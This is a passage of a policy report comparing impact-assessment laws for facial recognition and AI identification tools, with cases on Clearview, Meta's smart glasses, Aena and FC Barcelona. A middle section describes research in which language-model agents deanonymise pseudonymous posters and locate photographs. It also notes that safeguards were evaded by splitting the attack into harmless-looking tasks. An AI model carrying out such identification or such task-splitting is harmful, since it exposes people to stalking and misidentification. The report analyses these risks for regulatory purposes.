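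The risk questions are worth up to 169 points. Nearly two-thirds of these come from questions about data (up to 55) and the system's impact on people (up to 52). The rest come from questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. The mitigation questions, which cover consultation, data quality, fairness and privacy, are worth up to 77 points. If a project earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, the department deducts 15 percent from its risk score; otherwise it deducts nothing.

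The department then converts the risk score into a percentage of 169 to find the impact level. Level I goes up to 25 percent, Level II up to 50, Level III up to 75, and Level IV covers anything higher. Suppose a project scores 95 on risk, which is 56 percent, or Level III. With 61 mitigation points, it has 79 percent of the maximum and stays at Level III. With 62, it passes 80 percent, which reduces its risk score to about 81, or 48 percent, and moves it to Level II. A department that has filled in the form once can see which answers would gain the extra point.

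The impact level determines what the department must do next, such as how far people must be involved in the decisions. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), the department must have at least one outside expert check its answers at Levels II and III, and at least two at Level IV. It must publish the review or a summary before the system goes live. The reviewers start by checking that the impact level is right, but the department chooses them and may reject their recommendations if it gives its reasons.

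The 2023 version of the Directive also required the head of the department to approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, to approve a Level IV one. Only Level IV systems therefore needed approval from outside the department, and the scoring makes that level hard to reach. A project needs about 129 of the 169 points, or about 152 if it has earned the deduction.

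For early assessments, the Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is prudent for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. For risk questions, however, it lowers the score when information is missing, and much is still unknown at the start of a project.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises departments to complete the assessment questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, and to publish the second version. Only the later deadline is binding. The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its 2023 wording, requires departments to complete and release the results "prior to the production" of a system. The requirement to publish before launch was a late addition, which GCcollab's *Report on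 the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* had recommended.

For surveillance, the Directive's scope is the bigger problem. It covers systems that make or support an administrative decision, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines as one that can affect legal rights, privileges or interests. It would probably cover software that matches a traveller's face to help decide whether to admit them, but probably not a camera that follows people through a station and isn't used in decisions about them, however intrusive it was.

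### Before first use: the EU, China and New Zealand

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment "prior to deploying" a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most remote biometric identification. The requirement applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. The deployer must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if that harm occurs. It sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, and can build on an existing DPIA. An ordinary supermarket does not provide a public service in this sense, so it would need a DPIA for its cameras but not an Article 27 assessment.

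The article has not yet taken effect. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed the duties for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

Article 5 of the Act already applies. Since February 2025, it has banned police from using live remote biometric identification in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person. For those purposes, the force must first complete the assessment described in Article 27 and get authorisation from a court or an independent authority, with some leeway in urgent cases. Of the laws compared here, this one comes closest to requiring a licence.

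China's *Security Management Measures for the Application of Facial Recognition Technology*, in force since June 2025, apply to both companies and public bodies. Before processing facial data, an organisation must assess the impact on personal information, including whether the processing is necessary and whether its safeguards match the risk. Once it holds the facial data of 100,000 people, it has 30 working days to register with the provincial internet regulator and submit the assessment. The Measures exempt research and algorithm training, whereas California specifically requires an assessment for training facial recognition. Developers in China must still comply with the country's general privacy law, which has its own assessment rule for sensitive data.

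Under New Zealand's Biometric Processing Privacy Code, which came into force on 3 November 2025, an organisation must have reasonable grounds to believe, before it collects biometric data, that the processing is effective, that no less intrusive alternative would do, and that the benefits are proportionate to the privacy risk. The organisation decides how to document its assessment. It may run a time-limited trial to find out whether the system is effective. Such a trial would suit the shop, because its error rates were only estimates.

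### The laws compared

| Law | Who must assess | At what moment | Is the result published? | Who can block the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35 | Controllers, if high risk is likely | Before processing | Not required | The regulator, though it seldom hears in advance |
| US E-Government Act, section 208 | Federal agencies | Before developing or buying | Yes, where practicable | The agency; the budget office through funding |
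| Quebec private-sector act | Businesses | When a project to acquire, develop or overhaul a system begins | No | The business; the regulator under separate biometric rules |
| Washington facial recognition law | State and local agencies | Before developing, buying or using | Yes, 90 days before use | No veto; a court for most live use |
| California risk-assessment rules | Businesses above a size threshold | Before processing, including for training | No | The business |
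| Canada's Directive | Federal departments | At design (advised) and before launch (binding) | Yes | The department; the Treasury Board at Level IV under the 2023 version |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers, from December 2027 | Before first use | In part: public bodies register a summary, but police entries are not public | The deployer; a court or independent authority for live police use |
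| China's 2025 Measures | Organisations using facial recognition | Before processing | No; filed with the regulator above 100,000 people | No prior approval; regulators can order changes |
| New Zealand's code | Public and private organisations | Before collection | Not required | The organisation; the Privacy Commissioner can order compliance |

Three of these laws require an assessment before a system is built or bought, and two of those bind only public bodies. This is probably because a government can order its own departments to write an assessment before they spend public money, and can conveniently check for it at the time of purchase. Private product development has no such checkpoint, and companies guard their plans. Quebec imposes an early duty on companies anyway, but does not require them to show the result to anyone outside the business, which makes the duty hard to police.

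The early deadlines also depend on someone deciding to acquire or develop a system for handling personal information, which the assessment then describes. This works well for number-plate readers but poorly for an ability that comes as part of a system meant for something else. If a federal agency buys a general AI assistant to draft letters, section 208 calls for a PIA, but the PIA would naturally concentrate on the letters and the personal details in them. The assistant may also be able to work out where a photograph was taken, and the trigger would not prompt the agency to check for that ability.

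A few provisions do describe a capability. Washington requires agencies to list what a product could do beyond the proposed use, but only when the product is a facial recognition service. Quebec's private-sector act comes closer to a general definition. It has a separate section on technology that can identify, locate or profile a person, which is almost exactly the class of AI features this report covers. But the section only requires the business to tell people about the technology and how to activate those functions. It also applies only when the business collects information from the person concerned, so it does not cover someone whose photograph a stranger has uploaded.

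California's training rule is the best attempt to cover a capability while a company is still developing it. One part of it covers technology that identifies people physically or biologically. A developer that trained a general model on consumers' photographs and let customers use it to identify people by their faces would arguably be covered, while a developer that prohibited this use would have a good argument that it was not. A model's ability to work out where a photograph was taken would not trigger this part of the rule, because that is not physical identification. Nor would the ability to identify pseudonymous writers from what they write.

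## Do assessment duties reach the developers of a capability?

California's duty depends on the technology a company is training, whereas the GDPR places its duty on the controller. Suppose the hypothetical shop buys face-matching software that runs on a computer in its back office. The supplier trained the software on artificial faces and never receives a customer's image. The shop is the controller and must carry out the DPIA. The supplier is not a processor either, so it has no duty to help.

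Yet the supplier has already made many of the important choices, such as letting the software search a whole database. Article 25, on data protection by design, does not directly address producers, as the EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* acknowledge. The guidelines encourage producers to treat good design as a selling point. The article will still not cover a supplier that only ships software, even if the Digital Omnibus extends it to processors.

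A company can be a controller without ever seeing the data, so the gap in developers' assessment duties is narrower than it first looks. Bird & Bird's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on controllers and processors* gives the example of a retailer that hires a firm to do market research. The test is who decides questions such as whose data to use, for how long and who receives it. A supplier that decided these for its customers could also be a controller, though most leave them to the buyer, at least on paper. McAuley, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, asked the EDPB to clarify how much influence technology providers have over such decisions, especially where there is a clear imbalance of power. For example, a small shop might accept every default setting its provider chooses.

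The person using the technology may have no duty to carry out an assessment either, because Article 2 of the GDPR exempts "purely personal or household activity". In 2014, however, the EU's Court of Justice held that František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street, could not rely on the household exemption. Someone who scanned faces on a pavement probably could not either. That person would then be a controller using sensitive data and a new technology, and would have to complete a DPIA first, though no regulator is going to ask for one. Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers that provide the means for household processing, so a company that is itself a controller cannot rely on its customers' exemption.

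### When training uses personal data

Developers fall under the GDPR most clearly when they train on real people's data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) treats everything before deployment as development, including writing code, collecting training data and training the model. The opinion covers only models trained on personal data, and it mentions DPIAs only in a list of provisions that it does not analyse.

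Much of the opinion concerns whether a finished model still contains personal data. The EDPB would accept that a model is anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, whether through a deliberate attack or an ordinary query, using any means that someone is reasonably likely to try. Running a model that fails this test counts as processing personal data, and a company that deploys someone else's model should check whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the model passes, the GDPR applies only to any personal data the deployer then processes.

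The anonymity test covers people whose data trained a model but not others whom the model may be used to watch. A face matcher might reveal nothing about anyone in its training photographs and still recognise everyone whose picture its owner has on file. The EDPB observes that developers often design models to draw inferences about people outside the training data.

One part of the opinion does cover later uses. A developer that relies on its "legitimate interests" as the legal ground for training must weigh them against the interests of the people in the data. The model's potential further uses help to show what those people could reasonably have expected. A company that scraped holiday photographs to train a tool for finding people would have to address that use in writing, but would have to consider only the interests of the people in the photographs.

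### When the builder also runs the database

Clearview AI, a New York company, collects photographs of faces from the web and sells searches of them, mainly to police. According to the ICO's *Monetary Penalty Notice* (2022), a customer uploads a picture and gets back similar images from Clearview's database, with links to the pages they came from. Clearview reported on its website at the time that the database held over 10 billion images. Five UK law enforcement bodies had tried the service and run about 721 searches.

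The ICO divided this business into two activities. Clearview alone decided what to scrape and how to build the database, so it was the sole controller of the first. For each search, Clearview and its customer were both controllers, because the customer chose to run the search and Clearview chose which customers and purposes to accept. Clearview therefore had to do a DPIA for both activities, and it had never done one. It argued only that the regulator had no power over it, not that it had complied with the GDPR.

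The regulator fined Clearview £7,552,800 for this and several more basic breaches. Willkie's *UK Information Commissioner's Office imposes £7.5 million fine on Clearview AI* (2022) describes an accompanying order that required Clearview to delete UK residents' data, and to carry out a DPIA and submit it to the regulator if it wanted to resume. An honest DPIA would have found no lawful basis for the scraping, since the regulator could find none. But the duty to carry one out had applied since May 2018, and by the time of the fine, four years later, the company had built its database.

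The case has since centred on whether UK law covers a company with no UK office and no current UK customers. The GDPR applies to such a company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that the regulator had lacked jurisdiction. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025, upholding three of the regulator's four grounds of appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The law also covers a controller whose processing relates to another controller's monitoring, according to the official summary of the ruling, the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

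Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the three issues, relying on the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator. The judges must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its processing relates to its customers' monitoring, and whether work for foreign governments falls outside the law. By that account, Clearview has to win on the first issue and one of the others. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company denies monitoring anyone and argues that an order to delete data could end its business. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

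If the Upper Tribunal's reading stands, overseas companies that hold the data and sell searches of it will find it hard to escape the DPIA duty. The ruling would not extend the duty to a company that sells only the software, because it brings more controllers under the law without changing who counts as a controller.

### Provider duties under the AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to that kind of seller. Its main duties fall on the provider, whether or not the provider handles personal data. The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. For remote biometric identification systems, these duties begin in December 2027, as do the deployer's duties under Article 27. These systems identify people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a reference database, and do not include one-to-one verification.

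Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for the intended use and for foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. The provider must also test the system before selling it, using metrics and thresholds set in advance. For example, the supplier of the shop's software would have to consider that a guard might lower the software's threshold on a busy day, because that is easy to foresee.

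The provider then needs a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For biometric systems, a provider that has fully applied the official technical standards may do the check itself. If the standards do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them, an outside body must do it. Few of the other assessment duties covered so far involve an outsider.

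These duties are the closest thing in EU law to an assessment by the developer, but they are limited. The provider need only address risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or by giving customers information. Apart from banning a few practices in Article 5, the Act does not require the provider to show that its product is necessary, so an accurate, well-documented tool for identifying strangers could pass. The Act also exempts research and development before a system reaches the market. The risk process should start during design, but nobody outside the company can insist on seeing it at that stage.

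### Smart glasses that name the people in view

Most of these rules are relevant to a feature that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has been developing. In February 2026 The New York Times reported that the company planned to add face recognition to its Ray-Ban smart glasses. The feature, called Name Tag internally, would let wearers identify people and get information about them through Meta's AI assistant, according to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026). Meta had been discussing it since early 2025 and was considering whether the glasses should name only the wearer's contacts or also strangers with public accounts.

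The Independent's *Meta plans to add facial recognition software to its glasses* (2026) reports that Meta acknowledged the feature's "safety and privacy risks" in an internal memo and planned to launch it in a "dynamic political environment", when critics would be busy with other things. Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* reports that Meta considered releasing it first at a conference for blind people. The feature would obviously benefit them, and a serious assessment would have to give that benefit weight. On the day of the first report, the privacy group EPIC (2026) asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state enforcers to investigate and stop the plan.

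In June, WIRED found much of the system already in Meta's companion app, but switched off. Meta had added the core components as early as January, according to *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026). The system would convert each face into a template and compare it with templates stored on the wearer's phone. It would crop and index any faces it failed to recognise and keep them on the phone for later processing (*Meta Deletes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses App After WIRED Report*).

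Meta removed the facial recognition code from its smart glasses app, which was on more than 50 million phones, a day after the story appeared. Its spokesman called the feature purely exploratory (Ars Technica, *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, reports that Meta had also said the software "does not exist". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, confirmed that the app contained the code but that consumers could not use it (TechCentral.ie, *Meta secretly added facial recognition to its smart glasses*).

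Keeping the templates on the phone is a safeguard, since Meta would not receive a stream of strangers' faces. Meta would probably still be a controller, even without access to the matches, because it would decide whose faces the glasses could recognise. It could point to the on-phone storage to argue that the wearer is the one processing the data, but that argument is weak. The stored faces of unrecognised strangers would be the hardest part to defend in a DPIA, because those people have no account and do not know that anyone is keeping their picture, and the feature does not need the pictures to name someone's friends.

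### The order that makes Meta review its products

The US has no general equivalent of Article 35, but Meta already has a duty to assess new products there. In July 2019 the FTC announced a settlement with the company, then called Facebook, over earlier privacy violations. The settlement included a $5 billion penalty and a 20-year order that took effect in 2020. The order requires Meta to conduct and document a privacy review of every new or modified product, service or practice before implementing it. If the change poses a material risk, for instance because it involves biometric information, Meta must write a fuller statement of what it will collect, how it will use it, what it will tell users and which safeguards it will apply. Compliance officers report on the reviews to the chief executive every quarter, and an independent assessor examines the privacy programme every two years.

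The order's review requirement covers new products more broadly than anything in the GDPR, because the review does not depend on a finding of high risk. The order also requires clear notice and express consent before Meta uses face recognition in ways that materially exceed what it has told users. That rule protects users, so it may not cover a passer-by with no Meta account.

Meta's programme has a mixed record. In May 2023 the FTC said that the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in it, and that their breadth and significance posed substantial risks to the public. The agency proposed to bar Meta from launching new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme fully complied. Meta called this a political stunt and went to court to stop it. The outside assessor did find problems that the company's own reviews had not fixed, but the process took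 about three years to lead to a proposal, and Meta kept releasing products throughout.

Meta has since made its internal reviews quicker. In January 2025 it reduced its privacy team's influence over product releases and put time limits on risk reviews. In May 2025 NPR, the US public broadcaster, reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle novel and complex ones, which ought to include face recognition in glasses. There is a decent case for automating trivial reviews to save reviewers' time, but the scheme works only if the system sorts cases correctly, and the system would rely mainly on the product team's own answers.

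The table sets out who would have to assess the glasses if Meta launched them in the EU and the US.

| Stage | Who must assess | Deadline | People the assessment covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta trains a face matcher on photographs | Meta, under the GDPR if high risk is likely, and under California's rules in any case | Before it processes the photographs | Those in the photographs |
| Engineers decide whom the glasses can name | Meta, under the AI Act from December 2027 | During design, and complete before sale | Wearers and people in view |
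| Meta ships the code switched off | Probably nobody under the GDPR; arguable under the FTC order | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta turns profile photographs into templates | Meta, under the GDPR | Before the first template | Account holders |
| Meta switches the feature on | Meta, under the GDPR, the AI Act and the FTC order | Before launch | Wearers, account holders and people in view |
| A private wearer walks down a street | In practice, nobody | None | Nobody |
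| A security firm gives the glasses to its guards | The firm, under the GDPR | Before first use | People the guards look at |

Meta's position in June 2026 matched the third row. Code that has never processed a face does not count as processing under the GDPR. The FTC's order requires a review before Meta "implements" a product, and the company could say it had not yet implemented one. By then its engineers had already settled how the matching would work and what would happen to unrecognised faces, choices that became public through WIRED rather than through any assessment.

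The glasses also show why a user's assessment cannot replace the developer's. EssilorLuxottica, Meta's manufacturing partner, sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025. Suppose each wearer looked at 50 strangers a day and the feature gave a wrong name once in every 10,000 looks. A single wearer would see a mistake about every 200 days and might reasonably call the risk low. Together, 7 million pairs would scan 350 million faces and misname 35,000 people a day. Only Meta could see those totals, add a visible signal, exclude people who have not opted in or stop keeping unrecognised faces.

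### Abilities that nobody designed

Name Tag was a named project with a team and a memo. General-purpose models can also locate and identify people, although no product manager proposed that capability. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on four collections of photographs in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*. The models did badly on generic street scenes but reached 61 percent accuracy on images resembling social media photos. Shi and colleagues found that newer models can often locate ordinary outdoor scenes too.

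Unmasking pseudonymous writers looks even less like surveillance. Besides the agent described earlier, Lermen and colleagues built a four-step procedure. A language model extracts telling details from someone's posts, such as a job, a city or a turn of phrase. A search compares these with a large set of candidate profiles and returns the closest. A model then reasons about this short list to pick the most likely match, and rates its confidence so the attacker can discard weak guesses.

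The researchers set the procedure so that 99 of every 100 matches it made were correct, and used it to link Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles. It found 45.1 percent of the true matches, compared with 4.4 percent for search without the reasoning step and 0.1 percent for an older method that used no language model. When linking Reddit users' accounts across different film communities, it found only 2.8 percent, though the older method found none. Accounts that share little material are still hard to match. Every person in these tests also had a true match among the candidates, which a real attacker could not count on.

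Each step of the attack is something people want an assistant to do, which makes the attack hard to block with refusals. An employer, for example, might use the same skills to sort job applications. Li had earlier got past a model's safeguards by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks, and recovered 6 identities from 24 interview transcripts. Lermen and colleagues did not need to split it, and wrote that the ability "comes for free" with leading agents.

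An assessment before training could have predicted this kind of harm. Researchers had matched supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews in 2008, and others had shown by 2023 that language models could infer personal details from forum posts, so a careful assessor in 2024 would have listed identification as a risk. The assessor could not have known how large the risk was, because the same search gave 4 percent or 45 percent depending on how well a model could reason about the results. Without a figure, the entry would have been a sentence such as "the model may infer personal information", which is true of every general model and so doesn't help anyone make a decision.

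The law does not require developers to go even that far. A DPIA describes the processing that the controller envisages, and nobody envisaged this. Even with an early warning, the developer could have changed little. A model learns that certain roof tiles are common in Portugal from the same material that makes it useful to an architect or a tourist, and removing all such knowledge would ruin the model. A more promising approach would be to test the current model before training the next one, and to decide in advance what result would require new safeguards. The developer would then have a baseline, but might still underestimate a sudden improvement.

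### Testing before release

The best reply to this difficulty is to assess the model just before release, when it exists and its developer can still withhold it. The tester could repeat the published Hacker News experiment, giving the model the same tools that customers will have, and record the correct names, wrong names, refusals and cost. The tester could then repeat it with the task split into parts that look harmless. A similar test for location could use photographs taken at known places. Lermen and colleagues spent less than $2,000 on their agent experiments, so any large developer could afford such tests.

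Such a test would have the same bias as the Hacker News study, whose users were not trying to hide. The rate of wrong guesses is more reliable. It also matters because a confident wrong answer can send a stalker or an employer after the wrong person.

The tools are a bigger problem than the bias. *GEO-Detective* (2025) describes an agent that reasons in several steps and uses outside tools to locate photographs, and anyone can build something similar around a model after its release. Testing the model alone would therefore understate what it can do. The developer would have to test it with good tools attached and repeat the test when better ones appeared, much as the shop should review its DPIA when its software changes.

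EU law comes close to requiring such a test. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and assess "systemic" risks, which include large-scale harm to fundamental rights. The code of practice that many of these developers follow lists four risks they must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Identifying or locating people is not among them. A developer must consider whether other risks to fundamental rights are serious enough to count as systemic, but can decide that this one is not. The Commission could close most of this gap without new legislation by adding identification to the list.

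The high-risk rules would rarely apply to a general assistant, because it has no biometric purpose. A customer that turned one into a face identification system would take on the provider's duties under Article 25 of the Act. But working out where a photograph was taken or who wrote an anonymous text uses no biometric data, so those uses would fall outside the biometric category.

The GDPR may help more with models that run on the developer's own servers. A company that offers a public chatbot receives the photographs people upload and decides how the service handles them. The reasoning that made Clearview a controller for its customers' searches probably makes this company a controller too, so its DPIA for the service should consider the people in the pictures as well as the users. The company can act on the findings by refusing some requests, limiting bulk searches or suspending accounts.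 A developer that publishes its model for download never receives the photographs and cannot impose these limits on copies that people run themselves. It may owe a DPIA for its training data but not for what people do with the model, so a test before release is the last point at which it could withhold the model.

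## What have regulators and courts done when an assessment was missing or inadequate?

Regulators and courts have so far enforced assessment duties mainly against organisations that had already switched a system on. The best-documented case involves Aena, the 51 percent state-owned company that runs Spain's airports. In November 2025 Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, fined it €10,043,002 for using facial recognition on passengers without an adequate DPIA. Spain's official gazette (BOE, 2026) records a single breach, of GDPR Article 35. Aena had written several assessments and consulted the AEPD twice.

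### Facial recognition at eight Spanish airports

Passengers joined Aena's programme at a kiosk, which photographed their faces and linked the resulting templates to their identity documents and boarding passes. Cameras could then recognise them at bag drop, security and the boarding gate. Aena stored the templates centrally and ran a one-to-many search each time, according to Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program*. A one-to-one check would not have needed central storage, because a camera can compare a face with the photograph on a passport chip or with a template on the passenger's phone.

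Aena (2019) announced the first pilot, at Menorca with Air Europa, in March 2019. Pilots at Madrid and Barcelona followed, and the three pilots registered more than 62,000 users before they ended in June 2022. Aena began regular use at eight airports in October 2023. The Spanish Eye's *Spain suspends biometric processing inside all major airports* (2025) lists them as Madrid, Barcelona, Alicante, Gran Canaria, Tenerife North, Palma de Mallorca, Menorca and Ibiza.

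PPC Land misreports the fine as €1.8 million but gives the fullest account of the AEPD's reasoning. Aena first requested prior consultation on 23 January 2020, for the Menorca and Madrid pilots, and did so again that November, acknowledging both times that the processing was high-risk. The first request came ten months after the Menorca launch, too late to count as prior consultation for that airport.

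The regulator suggested a less intrusive alternative, contactless reading of the national identity card. Aena replied that this would identify people just as well but would not speed up the flow of passengers enough. This reply is central to the case because a controller that defines its purpose as the particular advantage of its preferred product can rule out every alternative, which makes the necessity test meaningless. To answer the regulator properly, Aena would have had to say how many seconds each passenger saved and why that justified a central database of faces.

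The AEPD also compared the system with QR codes, digital boarding passes and document scanners, and found that Aena had not shown why these fell short. The system stored the face template and the full contents of the identity document and boarding pass, which is more than a member of staff would see in a manual check. The assessments did not identify which risks still lacked safeguards. They also did not specify how often Aena would review them, what changes would prompt a review or who would be responsible. The AEPD also found that some documents Aena produced during the investigation differed from those it had used while the system was running.

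Aena's one argument that deserves sympathy is that the AEPD faulted it for using only GESTIONA, the AEPD's own risk assessment tool. A company might reasonably expect a regulator to accept an assessment made with the regulator's own tool. But a tool can only prompt a controller to justify its project, and the AEPD had already told Aena which alternative to consider.

Aena's other arguments were weaker. It claimed that each pilot and the later roll-out were separate projects, each to be judged by the standards of its time. The AEPD replied that the projects had the same purpose and followed the same procedure. If they were judged separately, an operator could divide a large system into pilots and never have to justify the whole. Aena also stressed that passengers had given explicit consent and that staff still checked everyone else's documents by hand. The AEPD accepted that consent could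 make the use of biometric data lawful, but held that a controller with consent must still do a DPIA.

In its press statement, Aena (2025) described the breach as the alleged infringement of a "formal" obligation, insisted that it had completed its assessments before the programmes began, and pointed out that no data had leaked. The AEPD's main complaint, however, was about substance, namely whether the airports needed the database at all.

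### What stopped the system, and what outsiders could see

Aena stopped the programme in June 2024, 17 months before the fine. A few weeks earlier, EU regulators had adopted the EDPB's *Dictamen 11/2024, sobre el uso del reconocimiento facial* (2024), an opinion requested by the French regulator on using facial recognition to speed up airport queues. The EDPB was willing to accept designs in which only the passenger holds the template or the key that unlocks it, but not central storage under the airport's control. Biometric Update quotes a passage from the Spanish decision, apparently taken from the opinion, which concludes that less intrusive means could achieve a similar result. The timing suggests that the opinion contributed to the stop, but the AEPD was also investigating a complaint by then, so the reason is uncertain.

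That complaint came in March 2023 from Fundación Éticas, a Barcelona non-profit, and an anonymous passenger. The foundation had asked Aena for the assessment in June 2022, but Aena withheld it as commercially sensitive. The foundation won its appeal to Spain's transparency council in April 2023 (Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno, *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG*, 2023). In September 2022, another applicant, in a separate case before the council, was told that the assessment was still in preparation. That may have been true, because Aena was then rewriting its 2021 Barcelona assessment and dated the new version October 2022. But the pilots had finished three months earlier, and nobody outside Aena had yet seen an assessment of them.

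After the fine, the AEPD's *Resolución sobre solicitud de acceso a la información pública* refused a request for the case file on grounds of public security, commercial interests and trade secrets. The regulator said the published decision was enough to satisfy the public interest. Readers therefore cannot check the AEPD's criticisms of Aena's assessments against the assessments themselves.

Aena's fine is Spain's largest under the GDPR, slightly above Google's €10 million fine in 2022, according to *GDPR Enforcement in Spain* (2026), a survey by the international law firm CMS. The AEPD could exceed €10 million only because the limit based on turnover is higher for a company of Aena's size. Aena's annual turnover is several billion euros, so it can easily afford the fine.

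The AEPD also ordered Aena to suspend all biometric processing until it completes a DPIA that complies with Article 35. This order may matter more than the fine, because Aena has said it wants to restart the programme as soon as possible and must first justify it to the regulator's satisfaction. It is unlikely to manage that with the same central store, so it will probably have to redesign the programme or abandon it.

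Aena announced in November 2025 that it would challenge the decision in court. No judgment appears to have followed by early December 2026. According to Ara's *Record fine levied against Aena for facial recognition at El Prat airport*, the company says it has deleted the passengers' data and no longer has any such system in its network.

### How FC Barcelona rated its own risks

Six weeks after the Aena decision, the AEPD fined Fútbol Club Barcelona €500,000 for a similar failing. In 2023, the club needed to update its records of about 143,000 members. It also wanted to stop people impersonating members, an aim IUSPORT's *El ilícito uso de la biometría para el censo del FC Barcelona* considers praiseworthy. Members could confirm their identity remotely by facial or voice recognition, according to datenschutz notizen's *Spanish AEDP v FC Barcelona*.

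FC Barcelona wrote a data protection impact assessment that rated 14 of 17 risks low, but Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, found it inadequate. PPC Land's *Spain fines FC Barcelona €500,000 for failing biometric data protection assessment* reports that the AEPD dropped a separate charge under Article 9, the GDPR's rule on sensitive data, so the fine was for the assessment alone. A controller can therefore break the law by assessing a project badly, even if the regulator does not find that the project itself misused sensitive data.

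A controller can easily reach so many low ratings because one guess about likelihood can decide the result. Rijo notes that assessors commonly score a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its severity on rough scales. Suppose a controller scores each from 1 to 4 and calls any product up to 4 "low". Because people cannot change their faces, the theft of members' voice and face templates is about as severe as a data risk gets, so it scores 4. If the assessor, who wants the project to go ahead, thinks a theft "improbable" and enters a likelihood of 1, the product is 4 and the risk is low. A likelihood of 2 would make the product 8 and the risk medium or high.

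The risk estimate also determines whether the controller has to consult the regulator, so an estimate that is too low removes the outsider most likely to question it. Regulators can correct such estimates afterwards, as the AEPD did here, but the club had already run its campaign.

### The price of a poor assessment in Spain

Spain has had an unusual number of these cases. In February 2023 the AEPD fined GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, €200,000 under Article 35 over its use of facial recognition to admit visitors to its 2021 congress in Barcelona. LaLiga, the professional football league, received a €1 million fine in December 2024 over biometric access to stadiums, according to Enforcement Tracker's *LIGA NACIONAL DE FÚTBOL PROFESIONAL*. ECIJA's *Resolución sancionadora de la AEPD por uso de datos biométricos* (2024), a law firm's note, describes a €365,000 fine for an employer that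 used biometrics to clock staff in. The breaches were an insufficient DPIA, poor information and weak security.

An earlier decision, on the supermarket chain Mercadona, shows how much fines for DPIA failures have risen. In July 2020 Mercadona began a trial of live facial recognition in about 40 shops to spot people whom a court had banned from its premises. Like the hypothetical shop, it scanned everyone who came in, including children and its own workers. In July 2021 the AEPD announced fines totalling €3.15 million, which Mercadona reduced to €2.52 million by paying early. Most of the total was for using biometric data without a lawful basis, and €50,000 was for the DPIA, which had left out the risks to employees.

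Four years later the AEPD fined Aena 200 times as much for a poor assessment as it had fined Mercadona, although Mercadona's turnover is several times larger. The AEPD may have come to take assessments more seriously, but the two fines are not quite comparable, because it also punished Mercadona for other breaches, whereas it fined Aena only under Article 35.

A good assessment can also lead to a different design. In March 2025 the AEPD received a request for prior consultation about a biometric entry system for visitors, workers and residents at a site of the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces. The request justified the need for the checks and described one-to-one authentication without a central database, the feature that had counted most heavily against Aena. The case for such checks is stronger at a guarded police site than in a boarding queue, so the comparison does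 not prove that Aena could have had the same reception.

### Sweden, Greece and Britain

Regulators have penalised small trials too. In autumn 2018, an upper secondary school in Skellefteå, Sweden, used facial recognition cameras to record the attendance of 22 pupils for three weeks. In August 2019, Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality 200,000 kronor (about €19,000), the country's first fine under the GDPR. The pupils' guardians had agreed, but the authority held that consent was not valid because the pupils depended on the school. It also found that the school board's risk assessment did not meet Article 35 because it did not weigh the intrusion against the purpose, and that the board should have consulted the authority before the trial.

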